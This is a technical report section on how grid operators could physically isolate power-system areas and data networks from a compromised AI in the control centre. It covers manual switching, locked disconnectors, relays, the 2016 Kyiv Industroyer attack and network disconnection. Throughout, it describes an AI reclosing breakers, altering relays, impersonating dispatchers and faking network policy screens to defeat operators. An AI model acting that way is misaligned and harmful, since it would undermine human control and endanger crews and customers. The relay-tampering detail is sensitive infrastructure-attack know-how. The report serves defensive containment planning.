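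Automatic equipment sends some closing commands. Many faults, such as a branch touching a line, clear by themselves, so utilities fit reclosing relays that restore supply after a short wait. Snohomish PUD also uses switches that open or close automatically when voltage disappears or returns. These devices could reconnect an isolated section even if the AI did nothing.

An unwanted reclosure can be worse than a failed isolation. After an area separates as a live island, its voltage drifts out of step with the main grid's. Joining the two at the wrong moment drives a very large current between them and can damage generators. National Grid's standard instructions therefore have staff check synchronism before closing a breaker between live sections.

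Ordinary safety procedures deal with reclosing, but they assume that the control room can be trusted. The US workplace safety agency's guidance, OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, has the system operator disable and tag reclosers and set remote-controlled switches to local control. Under Snohomish PUD's *Tagging Procedures*, the operator can place a hold on a device through SCADA or send somebody to do it on site. An AI in the control centre could presumably remove a hold that exists only in SCADA, and a paper tag warns people but does not physically stop a motor from operating the device.

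Remote commands can also affect the panel in the substation. At some Bonneville Power Administration substations, a dispatcher can switch off both the reclosing relay and the local closing circuit from a screen. An AI could use this function to stop a crew from closing a breaker at the panel, though not from opening it. T&D World's *Control Switch Relay Combine Switch, Remote-Control Solenoid Functions* describes a panel switch with a built-in drive that lets a remote signal turn the switch itself to "trip" or "close". Such a signal might therefore move the switch after a crew had left it at "trip".

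Physical measures are more reliable. *Types SDV-R and SDV-R-AR distribution circuit breakers*, a Siemens manual, includes a test to check that the breaker will not close, by hand or electrically, while someone holds the red trip knob out. This block lasts only until the person lets go of the knob and resets it. Another outdoor Siemens breaker has a fused knife switch that cuts off control power, so electrical commands cannot operate the breaker. The crew should open the breaker before using the knife switch, because without control power the protection relay cannot trip it either.

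Crews can also cut the control path further back. In the work Stokes describes, linemen locked off the battery supply to the control circuit, then removed the wires between the old RTU and the terminal panel. Without those wires, the old RTU could not have operated the breaker, whatever command it received.

The best protection is an open, locked disconnector in series with the breaker. The disconnector leaves a gap in the circuit, so no power flows even if the breaker closes. A motor may drive the disconnector, so the crew has to disable the motor as well. S&C Electric Company's *S&C Switch Operators—Type CS-2A* (1986) describes a motor unit with a handle that uncouples the motor from the switch, a place for a padlock, and a window for checking that the two have separated. National Grid's staff remove the motor's fuses or open its small supply breakers, lock the compartment, and put the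 key in a safe.

If a medium-voltage breaker in a metal cabinet has no separate disconnector, the crew can isolate the circuit by racking the breaker out, or winding it back on rails until it no longer touches the live conductors. Shutters then cover the openings, and the crew locks them shut. No remote command can reconnect the circuit through a breaker in that position.

### A manual switching sequence

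In the Bonneville Power Administration manual's worked example for a 230 kV line between two substations, the dispatcher opens the breaker at each end through SCADA. A switchman at each end then sets the breaker's selector to local, makes sure the disconnectors are open, and tags them. If nobody can trust SCADA, the switchmen also have to open the breakers. The sequence below adapts the example to that case, with details from the rules of National Grid and Snohomish PUD. It shows the order of the work, but trained staff would follow their own utility's procedure.

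1. The person directing the work gives the order by radio, by telephone or in person. The switchman writes it down, repeats it phrase by phrase, and reads the whole order back. Both must be certain whom they are talking to, a Bonneville rule that matters more if an AI might imitate a dispatcher. In an emergency, National Grid accepts notes on a plain sheet of paper.
2. The switchman compares the number on the breaker with the order, looks for damage, reads the gas gauge and the panel meters, and clears other people from the area. If a switch is in an unexpected position, the work stops until the switchman has consulted the person in charge.
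3. The switchman turns the selector to local and opens the breaker at once with the panel switch. If the panel switch does nothing, the switchman uses the lever or button on the mechanism.
4. The switchman reads the mechanical indicator on each pole and checks that the current has fallen to zero. A computer screen is not sufficient evidence at level 2 or above.
5. Only then does the switchman open the disconnector on the line side, with a hand crank if necessary, and look at all three blades to see that each has opened fully.
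6. The switchman uncouples the disconnector's motor or removes its fuses, locks the disconnector open, tags it, and takes the key.
7. The switchman records the times and reports to the person in charge. The crew at the other end does the same work there.

If anybody is going to touch the line, the crew must also test that it is dead and connect it to earth, but isolation alone does not require these steps.

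Power stops crossing the boundary on a tie line as soon as step 3 is done at either end. The later steps keep the line disconnected, and repeating the work at the other end protects against a mistake or a reclosure at the first. With few crews, it could make sense to finish steps 1 to 6 at one end of every tie line before sending anyone to the other ends, because one locked disconnector on a line is more secure than two open breakers that the AI can close.

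The slowest parts may be finding the right people and confirming the order. Bonneville Power Administration normally requires an inspection before the switchman asks for approval, and waives it only in emergencies or when the dispatcher allows it during trouble. Some equipment also takes strength to operate, and National Grid mentions that a person may need help to move a hand-operated earth switch at 400 kV.

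### What each device needs

Locks do not fit every device. *UFC 3-560-01* (2006) notes that workers normally cannot lock a single-blade disconnector that they open with an insulated stick, and must hang a danger tag on each phase instead. The lack of a lock matters little against a remote attacker, because the switch has no motor that a command could start. Gas-insulated disconnectors are harder to check because their contacts sit inside a sealed metal housing, and the crew may have to rely on an indicator to tell whether they are open. For electronically interlocked equipment of this type, National Grid lets the design at each site determine how it is secured.

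A switch may also be able to connect less load by hand than by motor. The motor on one of Snohomish PUD's high-speed switches may connect load up to the switch's full rating. A person using a swing handle may connect no more than 100 megawatts, and a person using a crank may only connect a line and one unloaded transformer, or join two live lines. A crew that isolates an area by hand may therefore be unable to reconnect it with the same switch and handle.

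| Device | Who or what normally commands it | Does it work by hand? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage circuit breaker | Control room through SCADA, or a protection relay | Yes, with the panel switch or a lever on the mechanism | Battery power for the panel switch, enough gas if it uses gas, and a safeguard against reclosing |
| Medium-voltage breaker in a cabinet | Control room, relay or panel | Usually, with a button or emergency lever | Racking out and locked shutters to make the cut last |
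| Outdoor distribution breaker | Control room, relay or automatic recloser | Usually, with an external knob or a button | Control power switched off, or an open disconnector in series |
| Load interrupter switch | Control room through a motor, or a crew | Usually, with a crank or handle | Load within its rating, then an uncoupled motor and a lock |
| Motor-driven disconnector | Control room or a crew | Usually, with a crank | An open breaker first, then an uncoupled motor and a lock |
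| Hand-operated disconnector, all phases together | A crew on a dispatcher's order | Yes, and only by hand | An open breaker first, then a lock |
| Stick-operated disconnector | A crew on a dispatcher's order | Yes, and only by hand | An open breaker first, an insulated stick, and a tag on each phase |
| Gas-insulated disconnector | Control room or bay controller | Depends on the design | An open breaker first, enough gas, a reliable position indicator, and the maker's locking method |

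## Protection relays and the balance of an isolated area

A breaker can also open without an order, because its protection relay acts on limits an engineer set in advance. Lightning and fallen trees routinely trigger relays, so parts of a grid often separate before a dispatcher knows of the fault. At level 2, the relays still work this way. At level 3, where the AI can change the relays, crews may have to switch without protection, and keeping an isolated area supplied becomes much harder.

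### Tripping without an order

The simplest type is the overcurrent relay. Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, list settings widely used on large grids: one relay trips at twice the normal current, and another trips when the voltage falls to 80 per cent of normal. A distance relay divides voltage by current to estimate roughly how far along the line a short circuit is. It trips at once if the fault is on its own line, but waits a fraction of a second if the fault is further away, so that a nearer relay can act first. A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it, and trips if they differ.

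These waiting times let relays back each other up. If the relay nearest a fault does nothing, one further back opens its breaker a moment later and cuts off a larger area.

Most relays need no link to the control centre, but some depend on links between substations. A differential relay on a long line needs measurements from the far end, and it normally stops protecting the line if somebody unplugs the link that carries them. PNNL (2020), a US national laboratory, studied a similar trade-off for distance relays, which give attackers fewer ways in when they have fewer connections but may also lose some functions. Anyone who cuts a substation's data links should therefore know which relays use them.

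Relays can separate the grids of whole countries. *Protection and automation issues of islanded systems during system restoration/black start*, a summary by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, mentions a 2015 blackout in which an automatic protection scheme unintentionally disconnected the tie lines between Turkey and Bulgaria.

### When relays cannot be trusted

Anyone who can change a relay's settings can make it open a healthy line by setting the limit below the line's ordinary current. Operators may mistake this for a real fault. A wrong trip can start a blackout if the line is inside an area that people are trying to keep supplied, but it helps them isolate the area if it opens a tie line they already want open.

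A limit set far too high is harder to notice, because the line works normally until a fault occurs. The fault current then flows until a backup relay trips or something burns through. Altered firmware, the relay's built-in software, can have either effect while the relay's screen still shows the correct settings. To test such a relay, a protection engineer has to feed it known currents from a portable test set and see whether it trips, which takes time at every panel.

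Missing protection is most dangerous when a crew closes a breaker. The line may have a damaged insulator, or an earthing connection that somebody forgot to remove. A working relay would reopen the breaker within a fraction of a second, but without one the resulting arc continues close to the crew. Opening a breaker takes energy away from the line, so it depends much less on the relay. A compromised relay therefore hinders isolating an area less than restoring it.

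Operators who discover the problem may also have to switch equipment off. MITRE's *Loss of Protection* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, notes that strict rules about protection can force a shutdown, which may be all the attacker wanted. A shutdown does little harm on a boundary line that is due to be opened, but it could do a great deal in a hospital district that depends on one substation.

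Attackers have disabled protection relays in a real intrusion. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes coordinated attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 against wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure* says the attacks hit more than 30 renewable energy sites. The attackers damaged firmware, wiped controllers, disabled protection relays and cut off remote control at many of the sites. Poland's electricity generation and heat supply continued.

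### Kyiv, December 2016

An earlier attack combined a blackout with an attempt to disable relays. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs it from public sources. The attackers probably entered the office network of Ukrenergo, Ukraine's transmission company, early in 2016 through infected e-mails to staff. In *Anatomy of an attack* (2018), Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, used recovered logs to trace their later steps. On 1 December the attackers created accounts on a machine that could reach the control network. On 12 December they tried one administrator password on more than 100 other machines, and by 17 December they had put their malware in place. Slowik links the group to Russian strategic interests.

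The malware, known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, waited for a preset time and then, without needing a person to direct it, sent valid commands to open circuit breakers at the Pivnichna transmission substation outside Kyiv. UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named* quotes Ukrenergo's statement that the substation lost all power at 23:53 on 17 December. The city's distribution company lost 144.9 megawatts of load and the regional company lost 58. Together that was about 203 megawatts, which UNIAN later reported was roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that hour. The Kyiv pumped-storage power plant also lost the supply to its own equipment.

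Ukrenergo's head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, said that staff quickly switched the equipment to manual mode and began restoring supply 30 minutes later. Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) quotes him as saying that everyone had power again within an hour and 15 minutes, which would be shortly after 01:00. Ukrenergo then put all its automatically controlled sites under local control until the investigation was over. A company that no longer trusted its control centre could do the same if it had enough staff to operate the sites.

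Sources give different figures for how many customers lost power in the 2016 attack. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues give about 225,000 for 2016 and 230,000 for the Ukrainian attack of 2015. The figure of 225,000 almost certainly belongs to 2015, since UNIAN and Dragos both use it for that year. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), a training case inspired by both attacks, also states that the 2016 attack interrupted more load but affected fewer customers. Tucker (2016), in *Ukrainian Power Company “99% Certain” Blackout Result of Cyber Attack*, reported between 100,000 and 200,000 people. This may be too low, because a fifth of a city of almost three million would be nearly 600,000 people, although electricity use is not spread evenly. Dragos' first analysis, *CRASHOVERRIDE* (June 2017), gives no number of customers. The 203 megawatts are the most reliable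 measure of the outage.

The attackers also had a tool meant to freeze four Siemens protection relays by exploiting a known flaw. A frozen relay does not respond to any command until somebody restarts it by hand. The tool failed because the attackers had entered the wrong network addresses for the relays, so its messages never reached them.

### What the attackers wanted from the relays

In 2019 Slowik argued that the blackout was only the first stage of a more destructive plan. As Dragos summarises the argument, the attackers meant to cut the power, take away the operators' view and control of the system, and finally disable the relays. Ukrenergo's staff would then have closed breakers by hand on unprotected lines, and excessive current could have wrecked equipment. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* quotes the estimate that the outage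 might then have lasted months or longer. In 2017 Dragos had expected such malware to cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days.

The attackers' choice of target supports Slowik's interpretation. The breakers were already open, so freezing the relays would not have made the blackout worse. The attackers could also expect staff to restore power by hand, because Ukrainian utilities had done so after the 2015 attack.

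Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues think the tool was meant to prevent automatic restoration and make manual restoration harder. This is also plausible, because many digital relays control their breakers as well as protecting the line. A crew that found a frozen relay might lose time working out how to close the breaker without it. The tool could have served both purposes, and it is impossible to tell from the code alone which one its developers intended.

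The timing makes Slowik's reading harder to accept. In Slowik's analysis, the malware started erasing files two hours after its first action. Counted from 23:53, that is 01:53, about 45 minutes after Ukrenergo finished restoring supply. One copy had its timer set for 22:27 UTC, or 00:27 in Kyiv, so it would have started erasing even later. Idaho National Laboratory instead dates the erasing to just before midnight. If Slowik's times are right and the relays were the last target, the crews had closed the breakers before the breakers' protection was due to fail. The attackers may have expected slower work. The 2015 outages lasted up to six hours, and in a restoration that long, the erasing would have started while crews were still working.

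Physical damage would also have required a fault or a severe overload before anyone restarted the frozen relays, because restoring a healthy line does not destroy it, even without protection. CIGRE considers busbar faults more likely than usual during restoration after a blackout, because staff switch so much equipment and the voltage surges are larger. But it adds that relays at the far ends of the lines can still clear such faults, with a delay. Slowik acknowledged that other safeguards might have prevented the damage. Slowik's sequence is a convincing account of the attackers' plan, but an outage lasting months is close to a worst case.

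The attack missed the relays because the malware had the wrong addresses, and malware running on a timer could not correct the mistake. An AI with live access to the network might notice that the relays were still responding and fix the addresses within minutes. After an attack of this kind, a crew should therefore check that a line's relay is working before closing the breaker, however urgent the restoration is. Crews that only need to open breakers need not wait for that check.

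### Why a live island needs fast automation

Once crews open every tie line of an area whose power plants are still running, the larger grid no longer makes up the difference between local generation and consumption. Any difference then changes the area's frequency very quickly.

The spinning generators store energy, and engineers describe the amount with the inertia constant, H. This is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the generators' full rated output. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, and they slow down. The frequency begins to fall at a rate of

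df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2H)

where f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is the power shortfall as a share of the generators' total rating. The 2 appears because stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1 per cent drop in speed releases about 2 per cent of the energy.

If a 60 hertz island with an inertia constant H of 4 seconds loses imports equal to 20 per cent of its generators' rating, its frequency falls at 60 × 0.2 / 8, or 1.5 hertz per second. It passes 59.3 hertz, a common threshold for emergency action in North America, in about half a second. An operator could not read an alarm in that time, let alone respond to it.

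| Shortfall, share of rating | Inertia constant H | Initial fall in frequency | Time to reach 59.3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 s | 0.075 Hz per second | 9.3 s |
| 5% | 4 s | 0.375 Hz per second | 1.9 s |
| 20% | 4 s | 1.5 Hz per second | 0.5 s |
| 20% | 2 s | 3 Hz per second | 0.2 s |

These times assume that nothing counteracts the fall. In practice, motors draw less power as they slow and power plants start to raise their output, so a small shortfall may never take the frequency as low as 59.3 hertz. The last row applies to areas that get much of their power from solar panels, which have no spinning mass. Batteries can respond fast enough to compensate, but they rely on software, which an AI might also control.

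Low frequency can damage turbines, so power plants disconnect themselves before that happens. With the settings that Maiti and Dey list, generators trip after nine minutes at 59.4 hertz, after 30 seconds at 58.4 and immediately at 57.5. If the frequency fell at a steady 1.5 hertz per second, it would reach 57.5 hertz in 1.7 seconds. Each generator that trips increases the shortfall for the others, and the island loses power.

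An area that was exporting power has the opposite problem. Its generators speed up when the tie lines open, and according to the same list, they disconnect immediately if the frequency reaches 61.8 hertz. If too many disconnect at once, the surplus turns into a shortfall.

Control centres normally correct imbalances with automatic generation control, software that adjusts the output of power plants. Maiti and Dey report that it runs every six to ten seconds, so the island in the example could collapse before the first correction. Losing this software to an AI would therefore make little difference in the first seconds, but it would matter over the following hours, when somebody would have to telephone the plants each time demand changed. CIGRE expects the software to be unavailable during restoration after a blackout in any case.

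### Disconnecting customers automatically

To stop the frequency from falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers when it drops to preset levels, a process called underfrequency load shedding. The relays are usually on distribution feeders, the lines that supply individual districts, and each one measures the frequency locally. They don't need signals from the control centre or from each other, because the frequency is almost the same throughout the island.

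Maiti and Dey list steps that disconnect 5 per cent of load at 59.3 hertz, 15 per cent at 58.9 and 25 per cent at 58.3, with no deliberate delay. Suppose these are running totals, the island's generators are already at full output, and consumption is 120 per cent of their rating. The first step comes after about half a second and reduces the shortfall from 20 to 14 per cent of rating. The frequency then falls more slowly and reaches 58.9 hertz about 0.4 seconds later. The second step leaves a shortfall of only 2 per cent. The frequency would then take another four seconds to reach the third step, and it would probably stop falling before then, because motors use less power as they slow. The first two steps take about a second in total, plus the short time that relays and breakers need to act.

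Such a scheme can handle only a limited shortfall. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard for North American grids, requires planners to design for a shortfall of up to 25 per cent of the island's load. In simulations, the frequency must stay within set bounds for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. The formula above measures the shortfall against the generators' rating instead of load. If the generators are at full output, a shortfall of 25 per cent of load is a third of their rating, and the frequency falls at 2.5 hertz per second when H is 4 seconds.

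The standard also requires planners to identify in advance which parts of the grid might become islands, including any that relays are designed to separate automatically. Planners must repeat the simulations at least every five years. People who want to isolate an area and keep it supplied would do well to cut along one of these boundaries, even if another crosses fewer lines, because planners have already studied whether the area inside could keep running on its own. They would need a paper list of the lines that cross the boundary.

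At level 2, load shedding should still work, although an AI in the control centre could reconnect the feeders by remote command. At level 3, the AI could raise or lower the relays' thresholds. The relays are spread over many substations, so altering all of them is harder, but a scheme can fail if only some do not respond. Crews can also weaken the scheme by accident. If they have already opened half of the feeders that have these relays, it can disconnect only the other half.

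Maiti and Dey consider fixed thresholds too rigid to stop a clever attack. They propose an AI program that chooses which breakers to open and how much generation to cut, and they tested it on simulated grids with up to 39 nodes. Such a program could react faster than the existing schemes and adapt to an unusual attack. But it would need authority over breakers and power plants, so it would carry the same risk as any AI with switching rights in the control room.

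### Protection without a network

Some equipment works without software. A fuse is a piece of metal that melts when too much current flows through it. Nobody can change its rating remotely, stop it from melting or make it melt on command. But fuses mostly protect small distribution lines and transformers, and a crew has to replace each one that melts.

Many older substations still have electromechanical relays. In a common design, the line's current turns a metal disc against a spring, and the disc closes a contact if the current is high enough for long enough. An engineer sets the limit with a dial or a plug on the relay itself. The relay has no network connection, so an AI at level 3 could not alter it. However, it needs the station battery to energise the breaker's trip coil, and CIGRE puts the usual life of substation batteries without grid power at 8 to 12 hours. In a longer blackout,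 the relay may be unable to trip the breaker.

Large transformers often also have a Buchholz relay, which detects gas or a surge of oil caused by a fault inside the tank. CIGRE expects the relay to clear some faults that electrical relays would miss on a weak island.

A governor controls the speed of a turbine by admitting more steam, gas or water when the speed falls. Older governors are mechanical, while newer ones are computers, which may have a network connection. Many have a droop setting of 5 per cent, so a 5 per cent fall in frequency moves the turbine from no output to full output. At that setting, a fall of 0.7 hertz on a 60 hertz grid would raise output by 23 per cent of the turbine's rating. That would cover the shortfall in the example if the turbines had enough spare capacity, but valves, boilers and water columns take seconds to respond, so load shedding has to keep the island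 running until they do.

Intact devices may also behave differently on an island, because their settings were chosen for a large grid. Fewer generators produce less current during a short circuit, and CIGRE warns that overcurrent relays on some transformers may not trip until a large generator has joined the island. It also warns that a governor tuned for a large grid can overcorrect on a small one, making generator speed swing more and more widely, and recommends slower settings. This advice is for islands started from a blackout with one or two generators. A live island that separates with several large plants running would have these problems to a lesser degree.

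Rejoining the main grid also depends on relays. Before a breaker connects two live systems, a synchronism-check relay compares their voltages, their frequencies and the timing of their waves. At generators, manufacturers usually allow a timing difference of only 5 or 6 degrees out of a full cycle of 360, according to CIGRE. If an AI may have altered the synchronism-check relay, the crew should leave the boundary open until an engineer has checked the relay with a separate instrument.

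### The order in which tie lines open

An area often has several tie lines, and opening one shifts its power to the others. Suppose an area imports 1,000 megawatts over four identical lines, each rated at 400 megawatts. With all four closed, each carries 250 megawatts. Opening one raises the load on each of the others to 333 megawatts, which is still within their rating. Opening a second raises the load on each of the last two to 500 megawatts, which is 25 per cent above their rating.

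| Lines still closed | Load on each line | Share of its 400 MW rating | Largest total import within the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 MW | 63% | 1,600 MW |
| 3 | 333 MW | 83% | 1,200 MW |
| 2 | 500 MW | 125% | 800 MW |
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 250% | 400 MW |

With two lines left in service, an overcurrent relay set at twice a line's rating would not react to the load. Over minutes, the conductors would heat up and sag, perhaps far enough to touch a tree. When one line then opened, the other would carry 1,000 megawatts, and its relay would trip. The crews would have isolated the area, but at a moment nobody had chosen and with the entire shortfall arriving at once. If an AI had disabled the last line's relay, that line could be badly damaged.

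Real tie lines seldom carry equal shares of power, because power divides according to each line's electrical properties. Some of it may also flow indirectly through a third company's grid. Engineers normally use the EMS to calculate the effect of opening each line, but they could not trust it at level 2. They would instead need a printed study or a computer that had never been connected to the control centre.

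The safest method is to reduce the transfer before each opening. In the example, the crews could open the first line straight away. Operators would then cut the import to 800 megawatts before the second opening and to 400 before the third. Before the last line opened, they would bring the import as close to zero as they could, so that the frequency hardly changed at separation. The people at the tie lines should rely on the meters on the substation panels, since an AI could change the output of power plants or connect more load during the work.

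To reduce an import, somebody has to raise generation inside the area or disconnect customers there. Dispatchers can telephone power plants, but the plants may have little capacity to spare. Disconnecting customers by hand is slow. If each feeder carries 10 megawatts, offsetting a 1,000-megawatt import would mean opening 100 of them. An exporting area is easier to prepare for isolation, because its plants only have to reduce their output.

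Crews could also stand ready at all four lines and open them together on a radio signal. A difference of a few seconds between them would probably do no harm, because conductors take longer to overheat, though a sensitive relay might trip sooner. But the area would lose the full 1,000 megawatts at once, and its survival would depend on load shedding. With 4,000 megawatts of load inside, the shortfall would be exactly the 25 per cent that NERC's standard covers. With 3,000 megawatts it would be 33 per cent, and the area could well black out. The grid outside would barely be affected. On a system with 100,000 megawatts of generators and the same inertia constant, a surplus of 1,000 megawatts raises the frequency by less than a tenth of a hertz in the first second.

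If the aim is to protect the neighbouring grid or cut power to the area, operators may accept a blackout inside. This needs far fewer people, since crews only have to open the boundary and keep it open, and nobody has to balance the island. Crews should still avoid overloading the last lines still connected, and if the area has to be dark, they must also stop any generators that keep running inside.

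In a blackout, the area's power plants lose the outside supply that runs their pumps and controls, as the pumped-storage plant in Kyiv did. According to CIGRE, hydroelectric plants need less than 1 per cent of their capacity for this and thermal plants about 10 per cent, which is why grid companies prefer hydro for black start. Operators who can choose when the blackout happens should at least warn hospitals and water works first, so that their staff can start the backup generators before the supply stops.

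## Disconnecting data networks

Opening an area's tie lines stops power at its boundary but leaves its data links working, so an AI outside could still send commands to the equipment inside. Cutting a data link is physically much easier than opening a power line, because there is no arc and anybody who can get into the right room can pull out a plug. But a grid company has far more data links than tie lines, and its engineers usually cut one by changing a setting rather than unplugging the cable, so an AI that controlled the settings could restore the link.

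The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guidance of July 2026. CI stands for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. The Directorate calls disconnections made through settings "administrative" controls and considers them only "minimally effective" at separating vital systems from other networks. It accepts them as a temporary measure while a company builds something stronger.

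### Cuts made by changing settings

A data network carries information in packets, each labelled with the address of its destination. Switches pass packets between devices at one site, routers pass them from one network to another, and firewalls discard packets that their rules do not allow. The quickest way to cut a link is to have a firewall or router discard every packet on it, by adding a rule to the device's set of rules, called an access list. A network engineer can add the rule from a desk, and it takes effect within seconds, but anyone with the same access rights can delete it just as fast.

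A virtual local area network (VLAN) lets one physical switch serve several networks. The switch records which socket belongs to which network, and it tags packets that share a cable to the next switch. SCADA computers and office printers can use the same switch without reaching each other, but a single command moves a socket from one network to the other. Some switches also copy VLAN settings to each other automatically, so one change can spread across a company. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against this, and against using VLANs to separate systems that need different levels of protection. Telecoms carriers often keep their customers' traffic apart with a similar labelling method, Multiprotocol Label Switching, which the Directorate does not consider secure by default.

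Route blocking removes the directions that packets follow. Routers exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and an engineer can stop them from passing on the addresses of the control network. An engineer can also create a "black hole", a route that makes the router discard any traffic for those addresses. Both are ordinary router settings that another engineer, or an AI with an engineer's account, can undo. Route blocking can also fail if somebody entered a fixed route by hand and forgot about it.

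In a software-defined network (SDN), the switches take their forwarding rules from central software. An engineer enters a policy, such as "no traffic between offices and substations", and the software turns it into settings for hundreds of devices. SDN can therefore isolate a whole region faster than the older methods, but anyone who takes over the central software can reconnect it just as fast. The Directorate warns that an adversary may exploit the gap between the engineer's policy and the settings on the devices. An AI could leave the policy on the engineer's screen unchanged while sending different rules to the switches. Correcting a switch on site might not help for long, because many of these systems regularly compare each device with the central policy and overwrite any difference.

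The Directorate does not rank these four methods. All of them can work unless the AI controls the management plane. If it does, none can be relied on, and they differ mainly in how many sites one command can reconnect.

An AI might gain the management plane well before it reached the relays. If network engineers log in to firewalls from office computers with their ordinary accounts, an AI that holds office IT (level 1) may already have everything it needs to control the firewalls. The Directorate recommends managing equipment over a physically separate network wherever possible, with its own sockets on the firewalls and routers and specially protected computers for the engineers. A company with distant sites may have to run this network over a carrier's lines, in which case it should encrypt the traffic.

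### Encryption over shared lines

Many substations connect over lines that the grid company rents from a telecoms carrier. The Directorate tells companies to treat every such service as "untrusted and potentially hostile" and to put an encryption device at each end. The device scrambles outgoing packets and rejects incoming ones without the right cryptographic proof. An intruder who controlled the carrier's management plane could stop the traffic, but could not read it or insert a false switching command.

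The grid company's own staff control the encryption devices, so an AI that held the company's management plane might be able to turn the encryption off. To make this harder, the Directorate wants a dedicated device that accepts configuration only from inside the protected network. It advises against relying on encryption built into the industrial equipment.

Encryption keeps outsiders off a link without cutting it. Like authentication, it does not protect against an AI that sends its commands from the control centre. A person at the substation could stop those commands by erasing the device's secret keys, but unplugging the cable is simpler.

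### Separate equipment and unplugged cables

The Directorate uses "isolation" to mean disconnecting and still operating, and distinguishes it from separation. A control network is physically separate if it shares no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers, with other networks. A company may have separate switches for its control network but still connect them to the office network through a firewall, in which case the control network is separate but not isolated.

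The control network has to be separated from the office network beforehand, because otherwise there may be no cable that disconnects one without the other. If one switch carries both networks, unplugging it stops both. If the SCADA server and the e-mail server are virtual machines (programs that each imitate a whole computer), they may run on the same physical machine, with no cable between them. Over long distances, a company that owns its cables can reserve a pair of optical fibres, or one wavelength of light within a fibre, for the control network.

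Once the networks are separate, a person can unplug the connection between them, and no software can plug it back in. The main danger is a second link that everyone has forgotten. A supplier may have installed a mobile modem for maintenance, or the site may have a satellite terminal or Wi-Fi. The Directorate asks companies to record all such links in advance, including any access that suppliers keep for emergencies. Someone who does not know why the cable was unplugged may also reconnect it, so the crew should label it and lock the cabinet.

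Switching off a router or server may not keep it off. Many have a small management computer that stays on and allows a remote restart, and some data rooms have power strips that can be controlled over the network. The crew should also unplug the power cord. When the device starts again, it will use its saved settings, which an AI may have changed.

| Way of cutting | Who commands it | Could somebody holding the management plane reverse it? |
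|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule or access list | Network engineer, usually from a distance | Yes |
| VLAN | Network engineer, usually from a distance | Yes, and the change may spread to other switches |
| Route blocking | Network engineer, usually from a distance | Yes |
| SDN policy | Network engineer, through central software | Yes, at every site at once |
| Encryption over a shared carrier | Grid company's staff, through their own devices | Not from the carrier's side; possibly from the grid company's side |
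| Separate equipment | Engineers, when they build the network | No, unless a connection between the networks remains |
| Unplugged cable | A person on site | No, though a forgotten second link may still work |
| Powered-down device | A person on site | No if the power cord is out; possibly if the device is only switched off |

The Directorate wants staff to inspect the routers' lists of known routes on both sides after a cut, and to test regularly whether one side can still reach the other. At level 4 the routers could return false results. A crew could instead run the test from a laptop that had never been on the company's network, and trace the cables by eye. The Directorate also tells companies to keep a printed copy of the isolation plan.

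These physical methods suit a single plant better than a transmission grid. The Directorate concedes that for companies with widely dispersed sites, complete physical isolation at each site "may not be operationally feasible". It recommends that such companies use encryption and better protect the systems that have to stay connected. The main difficulty is operating a site after disconnecting it. A crew can unplug a remote substation's data connection in a minute, but the control room can then neither see nor operate the substation, so the company needs someone there to do any switching. Dispersed companies may therefore be able to stop an AI's commands for some hours but unable to run the grid that way for long.

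### Where the five-step plan stops

The Directorate's five-step plan for a fictional transmission company removes remote access in the first two steps and cuts whole links in the other three. The company decides in advance which events will trigger each step. Cutting in stages reduces disruption to the business, but the Directorate says every plan must allow for total isolation as the final step.

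The first two steps mostly involve accounts and settings, so an AI that held the management plane could reverse them. Staff can carry out the other three by unplugging cables, provided the equipment is separate. An AI that could read the company's e-mail would also probably notice the first step, and could use the remaining links before staff cut them. If the AI is already in the office network, staff may do better to go straight to the third step and unplug the offices from the control systems.

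None of the five steps disconnects the control centre from its own substations. The plan is meant to keep an intruder out of the control systems, but at level 2 the intruder is already in them. A company could complete all five steps and still leave the AI connected to every remotely operated breaker. The Directorate recommends isolation points inside vital networks, to contain an attack and remove the attacker faster, but the example plan does not use any.

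This missing cut might be fairly easy to make. In a SCADA network like the one that Weiss, Nordström and colleagues modelled, unplugging the single communication front end would cut the AI off from every substation at once, without anyone visiting them. Large grid companies usually have a backup control centre with its own connections, and staff would have to unplug those at about the same time. The operators would also lose their remote view and control, but the relays would keep protecting the lines.

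### Three months in isolation

The first version of the programme, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guidance of October 2025, set a target for companies to be able to disconnect their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services. Companies should also be able to rebuild those systems completely from offline backups. The Directorate admitted that companies may struggle at first to achieve complete isolation, depending on their networks, business processes and staffing. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 guidance names a company that has met the target.

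CISA started its own version in May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA wants companies to plan for safe operation in isolation for weeks or months. The agency tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telecoms, internet and suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers "will have some access to the OT network", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, said in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) that the programme is about what to do when cyber security fails. If isolation also fails, CISA expects companies to replace systems or switch to manual ones, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state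 cyberattacks* (2026).

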